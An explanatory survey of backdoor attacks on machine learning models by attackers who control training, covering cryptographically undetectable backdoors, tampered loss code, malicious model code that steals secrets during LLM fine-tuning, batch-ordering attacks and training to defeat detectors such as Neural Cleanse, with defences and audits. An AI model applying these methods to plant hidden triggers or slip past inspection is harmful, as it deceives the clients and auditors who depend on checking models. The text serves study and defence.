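# Backdoors That Need Control of Training: From Tampered Loss Functions to Cryptographically Undetectable Constructions

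## What a trainer controls and what an inspector can see

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, an alteration that the backdoor's planter knows. Security researchers have built backdoors into neural networks since at least 2017, mostly by trial and error. One group plants a backdoor, another writes a detector that catches it, and the first group tries again. In 2022 cryptographers proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. Most such proofs assume that the attacker runs the training and can do more than slip bad examples into the training set.

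*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the usual example. A bank hires a provider, Snoogle, to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on records it had kept back and finds that it is as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any application guarantee approval, for instance a change to the least significant bits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that makes the change. The bank's test has almost no chance of catching the backdoor, because real applications hardly ever contain the right change by accident.

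Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor using three algorithms. Train, the honest procedure, takes data and returns a classifier h, which outputs 1 or −1. Backdoor takes the same data but returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, close to x under a chosen distance measure, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). In one of their constructions, the key is a fixed vector that Activate adds to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and use the backdoor. In another, the key is the secret key of a digital signature scheme, and each input needs its own trigger.

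The standard attack of the older kind comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained networks on a mixture of ordinary images and copies that had a small mark and a false label. On handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in a corner. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network output the attacker's chosen digit for at least 99.91% of marked images. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. On American road signs, the mark was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. One network made the same error, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it.

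### The poisoner and the trainer

BadNets straddles a line that matters for everything later. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to change anything about training, including the learning rate and the final weights, so long as the network keeps the architecture that the user ordered and reaches the accuracy that the user expects. What they mostly did was add examples. (In some of the digit runs they also had to adjust the step size and the batch size to make training converge, which someone who supplies only data could not have done.)

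A data poisoner can only add or alter training examples. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, limits this attacker to changing εn of the n training examples. Somebody else then runs the training honestly, so the attack succeeds only if the model learns the hidden behaviour from the examples alone.

A malicious trainer also controls the data, and with it several things that a poisoner never touches:

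- The code. The trainer can run a different program from the one that the client ordered and hand over its output under the old name.
- The loss function, which is the formula that scores how wrong the network is. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, so as to bring this score down. Whoever writes the formula can add a second goal to it.
- The order of the batches. A network learns from its examples a few at a time, with an adjustment after each batch, and the adjustments depend on the sequence. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that reordering the data may be enough to make a model perform markedly worse.
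- The random coins, meaning all the random numbers that training uses, including those that set the initial weights. One family of constructions in Goldwasser and colleagues runs the agreed algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and tampers with nothing except these.
- The final weights, which the trainer can edit by hand after training has finished.

The US standards institute, NIST, draws the same distinctions. Its taxonomy (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a NIST presentation by Vassilev lists control of the training set, the model and the source code as separate capabilities.

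A malicious trainer can do whatever a poisoner can, so a defence that stops every malicious trainer also stops every poisoner. But a proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor perfectly does not show that a poisoner can. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning alone would meet their strictest standard of undetectability. They base this judgement on the success of existing spectral defences, which look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a network, rather than on a proof.

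### What the bank can check

How closely a client can inspect a model depends partly on why it outsourced the training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two cases. A company without machine learning expertise gives the provider its data, lets the provider choose the network, and tests the model it receives. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computing power specifies the architecture and training procedure, and can examine every weight in the finished network.

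The weakest form of inspection uses only averages, such as accuracy on held-out data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this statistic access and define it mainly for completeness. At the next level, the inspector can choose any input and see the model's output. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test with this access can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even when given every weight. "Black-box" and "white-box" refer here to the inspector's access, although in much of the security literature they refer to the attacker's. As is usual in cryptography, a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

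Under either definition, an undetectable backdoored model passes the bank's accuracy check more or less automatically. Measuring accuracy on held-out records is an efficient test that needs only queries, so if honest models are accurate, the backdoored model must be too. It also follows that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in the natural data.

An inspector with full access to the weights can also see the training data under stricter versions of the definition. The inspector cannot see the training run, including its code and source of random numbers, because it took place on someone else's machines.

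### Measuring how well a test works

Suppose the bank buys a backdoor detector that flags 60 of 100 backdoored models and 52 of 100 honest ones. Its distinguishing advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. The detection rate alone would be misleading, because a detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0. If a fair coin toss decides whether an inspector receives an honest or a backdoored model, an inspector who relies on this detector is right 54% of the time.

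Computational undetectability requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as a security parameter n (such as the length of a signature) grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial in n. Because this definition only describes what happens as n grows, applying it to a network of a given size requires fixing n and estimating how much work the best known attack on the underlying cryptography would take.

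A stricter standard drops the limit on running time. The total variation distance between two distributions ρ₀ and ρ₁ is

d_TV(ρ₀, ρ₁) = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

with a sum in place of the integral when the outcomes are discrete. It equals the largest advantage that any test could have, however slow. Take a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six with probability 1/4 and each other face with probability 3/20. The six differs by 1/12 and the other five faces by 1/60 each, so half the total is 1/12. The best test on a single throw is to flag a six, and its advantage is 1/4 − 1/6, which is again 1/12. No cleverer analysis of that one throw can do better.

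*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves this second kind of guarantee for one class of networks, showing that the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is small even when the inspector has all the weights.

Two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible in total variation distance even when no known feasible test usefully distinguishes them. For example, a cryptographic random number generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An inspector with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never be wrong about whether a string came from the generator, so the total variation distance from true randomness is almost 1. Yet for a good generator, nobody knows a feasible test with any useful advantage. A backdoor that is only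 computationally undetectable may hide in the same way. The weights contain evidence of it, but an inspector is kept from finding that evidence only if some mathematical problem is as hard as believed. When the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is small, undetectability doesn't depend on such an assumption, because the weights contain almost no evidence of the backdoor.

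### Undetectable compared with what?

Each of these numbers compares two distributions, one of which is always the honest model distribution, meaning the distribution of models that the agreed procedure would produce. A claim of undetectability therefore has to specify that procedure, and the claim is much easier to satisfy for some procedures than for others. If the honest procedure already produces networks full of unreadable components, a few more will not stand out, but a client that would never order such a network learns nothing from this about the networks it does order. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to a 2024 construction in which even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which are scrambled so that nobody can work out how they operate. They consider their own honest models more natural, though these are still somewhat special because their first layer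 consists of random numbers that training never adjusts.

A client that let the provider choose everything may have the weights, but without an agreed training procedure, there is no distribution of honestly trained weights to compare them with. The client can only test how the model behaves.

### Why the key has to be worth something

Models that nobody has tampered with can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. In the example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person could not tell from the first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named the phenomenon and found that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones trained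 on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple, fast way to produce them.

There is a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose each input consists of n bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a classifier errs on a fraction p of all inputs. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use an inequality of Talagrand's, which implies that at least 1 − e^(−b²/n)/p of all inputs lie within b bit-flips of one the classifier gets wrong. With n = 10,000, p = 1% and b = 300, that is nearly 99% of inputs. So flipping at most 3% of the bits can turn almost any input into one that the classifier gets wrong. The argument leaves out a few inputs and assumes that the bits are independent, which is not true of real images and loan records.

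If an applicant with a copy of the classifier could use a published attack to find a change that flips its decision, they would have no reason to pay Snoogle for the secret one. Goldwasser and colleagues answer that their triggers are much smaller. For inputs with d coordinates, they need changes of about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the geometric argument shows that errors lie within roughly √d of almost every input, but doesn't rule out nearer errors in a particular network or an efficient way to find them.

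The backdoor key is most useful when the honest training procedure is robust, meaning that it produces models with no adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for such a procedure would produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore regard undetectable backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

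In 2022 there was no measure of how much the key adds. Bogdanov and colleagues supply one, called backdoor strength. It is the ratio of what the key holder can do to what the best efficient attacker can do without the key, given all the weights, and a backdoor counts as meaningful only if this ratio exceeds one. The comparison is limited to efficient attackers because someone with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that one of the 2022 white-box constructions, which hides its key in the random weights of a network of cosines, has a strength below one. No efficient test can detect this backdoor if the cryptographic assumption behind it holds, but an attacker without the key can still do more than the person who planted it.

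## Clean data, tampered training: altered loss functions and batch order

A provider like Snoogle, which runs all of training, has no reason to keep the dataset clean, because it can train on marked examples and delete them before anyone looks. Clean data matters more to an attacker who controls only one component of someone else's training, such as a software library or a storage system, and whose victim collected the data and trusts it. Of two attacks from the early 2020s that start from this position, one changes the code that computes the loss and the other changes which examples the network sees together.

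### A second objective in the loss

Much of the code in a machine learning project comes from outside the organisation that runs it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) consider an attacker who maliciously changes the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker knows only the general task and the likely architectures.

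Honest loss code runs the network on a batch of inputs x with labels y and returns the loss, ℓ_m. The compromised code also makes altered copies of the inputs in memory, adds the trigger to each copy and gives it the label that the attacker wants. For the simplest backdoor, it draws a small pattern on each photograph and changes the label to "hen". It then computes a second loss, ℓ_m*, on these copies and returns a weighted sum:

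ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m*

The rest of the training program, which nobody has touched, minimises this sum, so the network learns both tasks. The triggered copies exist only while the program processes the batch, and the stored dataset never changes. (An optional third term can penalise whatever a particular detector looks for.)

The attacker has to balance the two terms without ever seeing a result. If α₁ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor. If it is too large, the network gets worse at its main task and the victim may notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave the choice to the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), an existing method for training one network on several tasks. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. MGDA computes a gradient for each loss and chooses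 the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α₀∇ℓ_m + α₁∇ℓ_m*‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative.

For a network with two weights, a main-task gradient of (3, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 1), the squared length of the combined gradient is 9α₀² + α₁², which is smallest when α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.9. The combined gradient is then (0.3, 0.9), and a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate, even though the main-task gradient is three times as long. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination would be zero and the weights would not change.

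It is less clear how much the attack needs MGDA. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared it with fixed, equal coefficients on one task, reading two-digit numbers, with two backdoors in the model. MGDA gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task and just over 95% on each backdoor, while the fixed coefficients gave 94.5% on the main task and 93% to 94% on the backdoors. The paper describes the main-task gain as at least 3%, but its figures differ by only about 1.6 points. An attacker using equal coefficients would have done nearly as well here, although the choice of coefficients might matter more for a harder backdoor.

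### Triggers that switch the task

Each pair of accuracies below lists the clean model first and the backdoored model second. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained network.

| Main task | Trigger | Behaviour when triggered | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
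| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read a two-digit number | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
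| Judge a film review | A director's name | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object-recognition models used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Like the BadNets backdoors, these make the model give the same wrong answer for every triggered input.

The number-reading and face-counting backdoors switch the network to a different task. Without a trigger pattern, the number reader outputs 73 for a handwritten 73. It outputs 10, the sum of the digits, when one pattern appears in the corner of the image, and 21, their product, when another does. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have automated cheque processing in mind, where either change would alter the amount paid.

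The face counter is more worrying, because a shop or office might install one to avoid identifying anybody. When the attacker turns off a particular pixel, the model outputs a code for a person instead of a count. Each of four chosen people has a code, and 0 means that none of them is in the picture. The model output the correct code 62% of the time, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider high for a network and a dataset not designed for identification. But a blind attacker needs more information for this backdoor than for the others. To produce the labels for the second loss, the malicious code must identify who is in each training photograph, using either the image's metadata or a face classifier that the attacker supplies.

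The backdoored film-review model classifies a review as positive if it mentions Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. Ordinary reviewers trigger the backdoor when they mention him to insult another film, so nobody needs to alter the input.

A data poisoner could probably plant several of these backdoors too, since BadNets planted the simple ones mostly by adding examples. But an attacker who controls the code can also defeat a defence against data poisoning. The defence limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment, on the assumption that poisoned examples are rare enough for the noise to hide their influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made it strong enough to stop a backdoor when 1% of the training set was poisoned. Their compromised loss code still reached 99% backdoor accuracy, with main-task accuracy unchanged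 at 66%, because the second loss is present in every batch.

### Reviewing the code and reading the logs

An audit of the dataset would find nothing because the data contains no marked or mislabelled examples. Detectors that compare clean examples with poisoned ones, including the spectral defences, have no poisoned examples to compare.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that a careful reader of the source code could find the attack. But their version for Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of language models, passed all of the library's unit tests. The tests for loss code in Transformers and two other popular libraries checked only the shape of the result, not its value. Four years later, *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) still described the tests in these libraries as basic.

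Logs of time and memory might help detect the attack, since the second loss takes extra computation. But the victim has to know how much time and memory training should take on that hardware with those settings, and most people don't. The attacker can also reduce the overhead by tampering with only some of the batches. On the film reviews, altering half the examples in a tenth of the batches lowered the main task's score by about 0.2 or 0.3 points.

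Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a more specific check. Training software keeps a computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss, and a second loss adds branches to it. An expert could inspect and sign the graph of an honest run, and the training program could compare each new graph with the signed one. It would have to do this at every step, because a backdoor can take hold even if the attack runs in only some steps. The researchers assume that the attacker controls only the loss code. The check would also fail if that code could change the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do this.

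By 2026 the same problem had reached the fine-tuning of language models. Many models on public platforms come with their own code, which users must run to load them. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. In their attack, a company fine-tunes one of these models on private data, using its own machines and training scripts. The malicious model code makes the network memorise passwords and similar secrets from that data, and the attacker later extracts them with special queries to the finished model. In tests on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters under the usual settings, the attack recovered nearly all of the synthetic secrets that the researchers had planted, but recovery fell when there were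 many more to memorise.

Li and colleagues ran four standard code scanners on the code for their 2026 attack, and none raised an alert. They also had two AI models audit the code, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. Neither recognised it as a backdoor or as data theft in any run, and both took it for unusual engineering. The loss log did not help either, because the malicious objective changes the weights but adds nothing directly to the reported loss, so the logged curve stays close to that of a clean run. In the blind attack of 2020, by contrast, the training program receives a loss that includes the backdoor term, so a log could at least record an odd value.

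Li and colleagues expect that an auditor could still notice unusually sized weight updates in particular layers, or unexpected branches in the computational graph, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted to check. Tracing the training data through the model code by hand might also reveal the attack. Li and colleagues did not test these methods, but they did test limiting and randomising the updates, the kind of defence that failed against the blind attack. At one setting, this stopped their attack completely but also destroyed more than half of what the model gained from fine-tuning. Malicious model code could also switch the defence off.

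An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with other parts of a language model's training. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) alters the diffusion process from which models learn to produce text by filling in masked words.

### Honest examples in a dishonest batch

The second attack uses genuine images, correct labels and unmodified loss code. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) places the attacker between the stored data and the network, in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that picks examples at random. The attacker controls only which examples make up each batch.

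This can be enough because training doesn't respond to the examples individually. It averages their gradients and moves the weights by the average, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. So the attacker privately builds a poisoned batch X̂ with triggers and false labels, works out the gradient it would produce, and looks for a batch X_i of genuine examples from the dataset X that produces almost the same one:

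minimise ‖∇L(X̂, θ) − ∇L(X_i, θ)‖² over batches X_i drawn from X,

where θ stands for the current weights and L for the average loss on a batch. The network never processes X̂, but its weights move almost as if it had.

A model with two weights, small enough to work through by hand, gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss is the squared difference between score and label. The current weights are (0.5, 0), so the model ignores x₂. The attacker wants the model to answer +1 to the input (−1, 4), whose correct label is −1. The trigger is x₂ = 4, and without it the input would be (−1, 0).

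A poisoned batch might contain (−1, 4) with the false label +1, which has gradient (3, −12), and the ordinary example (1, 0) with its correct label +1, which has gradient (−1, 0). The average is (1, −6). Now suppose that the dataset contains these four examples, all with the correct label +1:

| Example | Input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −9) | (3, −9) |
| B | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| C | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
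| D | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

The gradients of A and B average (1, −6), an exact match. With a step size of 0.025, a batch of A and B moves the weights from (0.5, 0) to (0.475, 0.15). The triggered input now scores 0.125, so the model answers +1. Without the trigger, the input scores −0.475, and the model still answers it correctly, along with A, B, C and D. A batch of all four would have had an average gradient of (1, 0), leaving w₂ at zero and creating no backdoor.

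If C and D arrive in the next batch, they push w₂ below zero and remove the backdoor. The attacker in this example must withhold them, or at least keep supplying A and B. Shumailov and colleagues do something similar. Their title and abstract mention data ordering, but for backdoors they use what they call batch replacement, in which examples may repeat or never appear.

### When matching fails

A good match may not exist. Shumailov and colleagues give an example in which the attacker wants the gradient (1, 1) but every genuine gradient has the form (z, 2z). If the misses in the two coordinates are added, the nearest is (0.5, 1), which misses by 0.5 in the first coordinate. Straight-line distance picks a slightly different point and also leaves a gap. Shumailov and colleagues therefore assume that genuine gradients vary in every direction.

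That assumption can't hold exactly for the networks they attacked. Their main backdoor experiments trained VGG16, an image classifier with millions of weights, on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. At any point in training, the gradients from those images can span at most 50,000 of the millions of dimensions in weight space. The attacker can only hope that the poisoned gradient lies mostly in the directions those gradients span.

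Finding a match can take a long search even where one exists. Suppose each batch gradient is a single, normally distributed number, and the attacker wants a 99% chance of coming within a tenth of a standard deviation of a target. A formula derived by Shumailov and colleagues gives about 56 random batches if the target is the average gradient, but about 5,000 if it is three standard deviations away. With two independent coordinates, a single batch has to be close in both, so reaching the average takes about 720 batches instead of 56. Their appendix extends the formula to many coordinates, but the result looks too optimistic because it lets different batches match different coordinates.

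In practice they drew 300 random batches and used the one whose gradient was closest to the poisoned gradient. This was often good enough, presumably because repeated updates in roughly the right direction can train the backdoor without matching the poisoned gradient exactly.

### How well the backdoors worked

The experiments used two triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole image and nine white lines near the top. The table gives the percentage, for three batch sizes, of triggered test images that VGG16 put in the attacker's chosen class. The ± figures show how much the result varied with the choice of class. An attacker without access to the model trains a substitute network on the same batches and matches gradients on that instead.

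| Training | 32 per batch | 64 per batch | 128 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Marked, mislabelled data | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Flag, access to model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, no access | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, access to model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| White lines, no access | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

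Shumailov and colleagues report headline success rates of 91% with access to the model and 68% without. Both are for the flag trigger, but they come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the success rate was about 35 points lower without access. The white lines barely worked for an attacker without access. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal throughout, so the bank's usual test would not have caught any of these models.

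Most models learned the trigger after three to five of the chosen batches, although the paper gives the number used in the final phase as 10, 80 and 90 in different places. The researchers also backdoored a small classifier that sorts news stories by topic, using a string of 50 commas as the trigger. When the attacker had access to the model and the batch size was 32, the trigger worked 69% of the time, compared with 16% with no attack. With batches of 128, it worked 5% of the time.

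An attacker can plant a backdoor in a small network using only genuine data, but marked data works far more reliably. An attacker who can add a few percent of bad examples is therefore better placed than one limited to genuine data, unless someone is checking the data.

No published work seems to show that batch order alone can backdoor a large language model. The nearest result uses poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied where the poisoned examples fell during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Twenty were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, and the attack worked best when they were spread evenly throughout. An honest shuffle already spreads them evenly, so a poisoner who controlled the order could not have done better with any of the other arrangements tested.

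### Slowing and spoiling training

Wrecking a model by reordering its data is much easier than backdooring it. Shumailov and colleagues explain why the order matters at all by expanding the effect of N batches on the weights, with step size η:

θ_{N+1} ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁)

The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the ones before it, so it depends on the order, and an attacker can arrange the batches so that it hinders learning. Calculating the second sum directly takes a lot of computation, so the attacks instead sort the examples by loss, for example from easiest to hardest.

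Sorting individual examples so that each batch contained only easy ones or only hard ones cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. The lower figures are the best scores from the whole of training, and the networks reached them in the first epoch (the first pass through the data), while the attacker was still only observing. Once the attacker began reordering the data, the image classifiers did little better than guess.

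Changing only the order of the batches, and not their contents, did less damage. ResNet-18 still reached 78% to 80% accuracy, and the news classifier was unharmed. Much of the remaining damage may have had little to do with order, because the attacker also reused the same batches and the same random crops and rotations of the images in every epoch. The crops and rotations normally change each time, which keeps a network from memorising its data. When the researchers drew new batches and new crops every epoch and attacked only the order, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 10–15 points to less than 2.

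Even brief interference can have a lasting effect. In one test, the attacker sorted the batches by loss only during the tenth epoch, and the network was still 3 points behind at epoch 100.

The latest work on order alone reports a smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to choose an opening sequence that would make parts of a network output zero and stop learning. On MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, placing 100 chosen examples first lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Some of the difference may be chance, because each setting was run only once and choosing 20 examples did more harm than choosing 50. In the same study, poisoning again did more damage than reordering. Adding 200 synthetic examples to an honestly shuffled training set usually lowered accuracy to between 86% and 88%.

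### Checking the order

If an attacker wants to spoil the model, ordinary accuracy logs will usually show that something is wrong, but not whether an attacker caused it, since poor settings can also ruin training. A drop in accuracy of a point or two would look like bad luck.

A batch-order backdoor leaves much less evidence. The data is clean, and a review of the training script may find nothing because the tampering may be in a disk or a storage service. The loss and accuracy curves may also look normal. If anyone keeps a record of which examples went into which batch, that record will differ from a normal run's.

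If the honest procedure uses every example once per epoch, counting how often each example appears would expose batch replacement. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker inserted up to 20 chosen batches for every 50,000 images, which is about 1.3% of the total for batches of 32. An exact count would easily reveal a change that small, though an average would not. Counting would miss an attacker who only reorders the examples, since each would still appear once.

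To detect reordering, an auditor has to know what the order should have been. Shumailov and colleagues ask developers to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. If the training program derives the order from a seed, a starting number fixed in advance, an auditor with the same seed and software can recompute every batch and compare it with the log. The log has to record which examples reached the network, for instance with a digital fingerprint of each one. A list of the examples the program requested would match the expected order even if a compromised disk had returned different ones.

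All of this assumes that the victim runs the training or can trust its records. A client who outsources training gets only the logs the provider chooses to hand over, so Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, have several providers repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

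## Training a model to pass a particular detector

A client who can't check the training run can still test the finished model with a backdoor detector. Most detectors for image classifiers rely on one of two signs: unusual activity inside the network when it processes a triggered image, or an unusually small patch that pushes almost any image into one class. Researchers found both signs in models whose makers had not tried to hide them. A malicious trainer who knows which sign the client will check for can suppress it by adding a term to the training objective.

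### Unusual activity inside the network

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the output layer uses to choose a class. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain why a trigger should leave a trace in the representation. A network with the BadNets road-sign backdoor correctly labels a real speed-limit sign based on the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a yellow sticker, but based on the features of the stop sign and the sticker.

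Activation clustering takes the training images that the network puts in one class, compresses the network's representation of each image to a few numbers, and splits the images into two groups with the k-means algorithm. Because k-means returns two groups even when the data is clean, the defender then trains a new network without one group and uses it to classify the images left out. If the new network puts most of them in another class, their labels were probably false.

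The defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) instead finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the images that lie farthest along it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the average triggered representation differs from the average clean one by a vector δ, this difference adds ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² to the variance in the direction of δ. Suppose the ordinary variance is about 1 in every direction and ε = 0.1. A δ of length 10 then adds 9, which stands out clearly, but a δ of length 1 adds only 0.09, which is easy to miss.

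Both methods need the training data with the poisoned examples still in it, and they can miss subtle triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves clean and poisoned representations too close together to separate well.

### Suspiciously small triggers

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, needs only the model and some clean images. For each class y*, it searches for a pattern p and a mask w that turn clean images into members of that class:

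x′ = (1 − w) ⊙ x + w ⊙ p

minimise ‖w‖₁ + L(f(x′), y*)

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the pattern covers the image where w is 1 and leaves the image unchanged where w is 0. The first term of the loss keeps the patch small, and the second makes the patch work.

Suppose the smallest working patches for nine of ten classes cover 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 64, 65, 66 and 70 pixels, and the patch for the tenth covers 12. The median is 61.5 pixels, and the median distance from it is 3 pixels. The tenth class is 49.5 pixels from the median, which gives it an anomaly index of about 11 after the usual scaling. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if any class has an index above 2.

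Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch for each class. A large enough patch will fool any image classifier, so the method works only if much smaller patches fool backdoored models. It can't find the Ed Wood backdoor, whose trigger isn't a patch. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that it can also miss triggers that blend a pattern into the whole image or warp it slightly.

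Later detectors search for a wider range of triggers. FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), assumes that triggered images share the same values on a few internal features, even if the trigger looks different on each image. That is, their representations a satisfy m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t for some small mask m and pattern t. FeatureRE searches jointly for an image alteration and a feature pattern, and flags a class if the alteration succeeds more than 80% of the time. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) combines these approaches in one framework that covers triggers built from pixels and from internal features.

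### Putting a detector in the training loop

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, train on clean and triggered images with the objective

L(f_θ(x), y) + L_rep(z_θ(x)),

where z_θ(x) is the representation of image x and y is its label, which for triggered images is the class the attacker wants. The first term teaches the network both its ordinary task and the backdoor. The second penalises differences between the representations of clean and triggered images.

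The attacker can tailor the penalty to one defence. Neural Cleanse includes a repair step that first removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. Tan and Shokri train the network to shrink the activations of its backdoor neurons by a factor of 100,000 or more while still classifying as before. If a neuron averages 2 on clean images and 12 on triggered ones, the difference falls from 10 to 0.0001, so the repair step removes useful neurons first. On a network that recognises German traffic signs, the repair eliminated the ordinary backdoor and reduced accuracy by about 8%. When the backdoor neurons' activations had been shrunk, accuracy collapsed and the backdoor worked better as the repair removed more neurons.

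A more general version, which Tan and Shokri call adversarial embedding, uses a second network as the penalty. This discriminator, D, receives a representation H(x) and guesses whether the image had a trigger, with B(x) = 1 if it did and 0 if not. The discriminator minimises its own loss, L_D, while the classifier minimises

L(f_θ(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

The minus sign rewards the classifier for increasing the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the weight of this reward. A discriminator that assigns 90% probability to the correct label has a loss of about 0.11. If clean and triggered images are equally common and the discriminator cannot tell them apart, its lowest possible average loss is about 0.69, which it reaches by assigning 50% probability to each label. As the two networks train against each other, the representations of clean and triggered images should become more alike.

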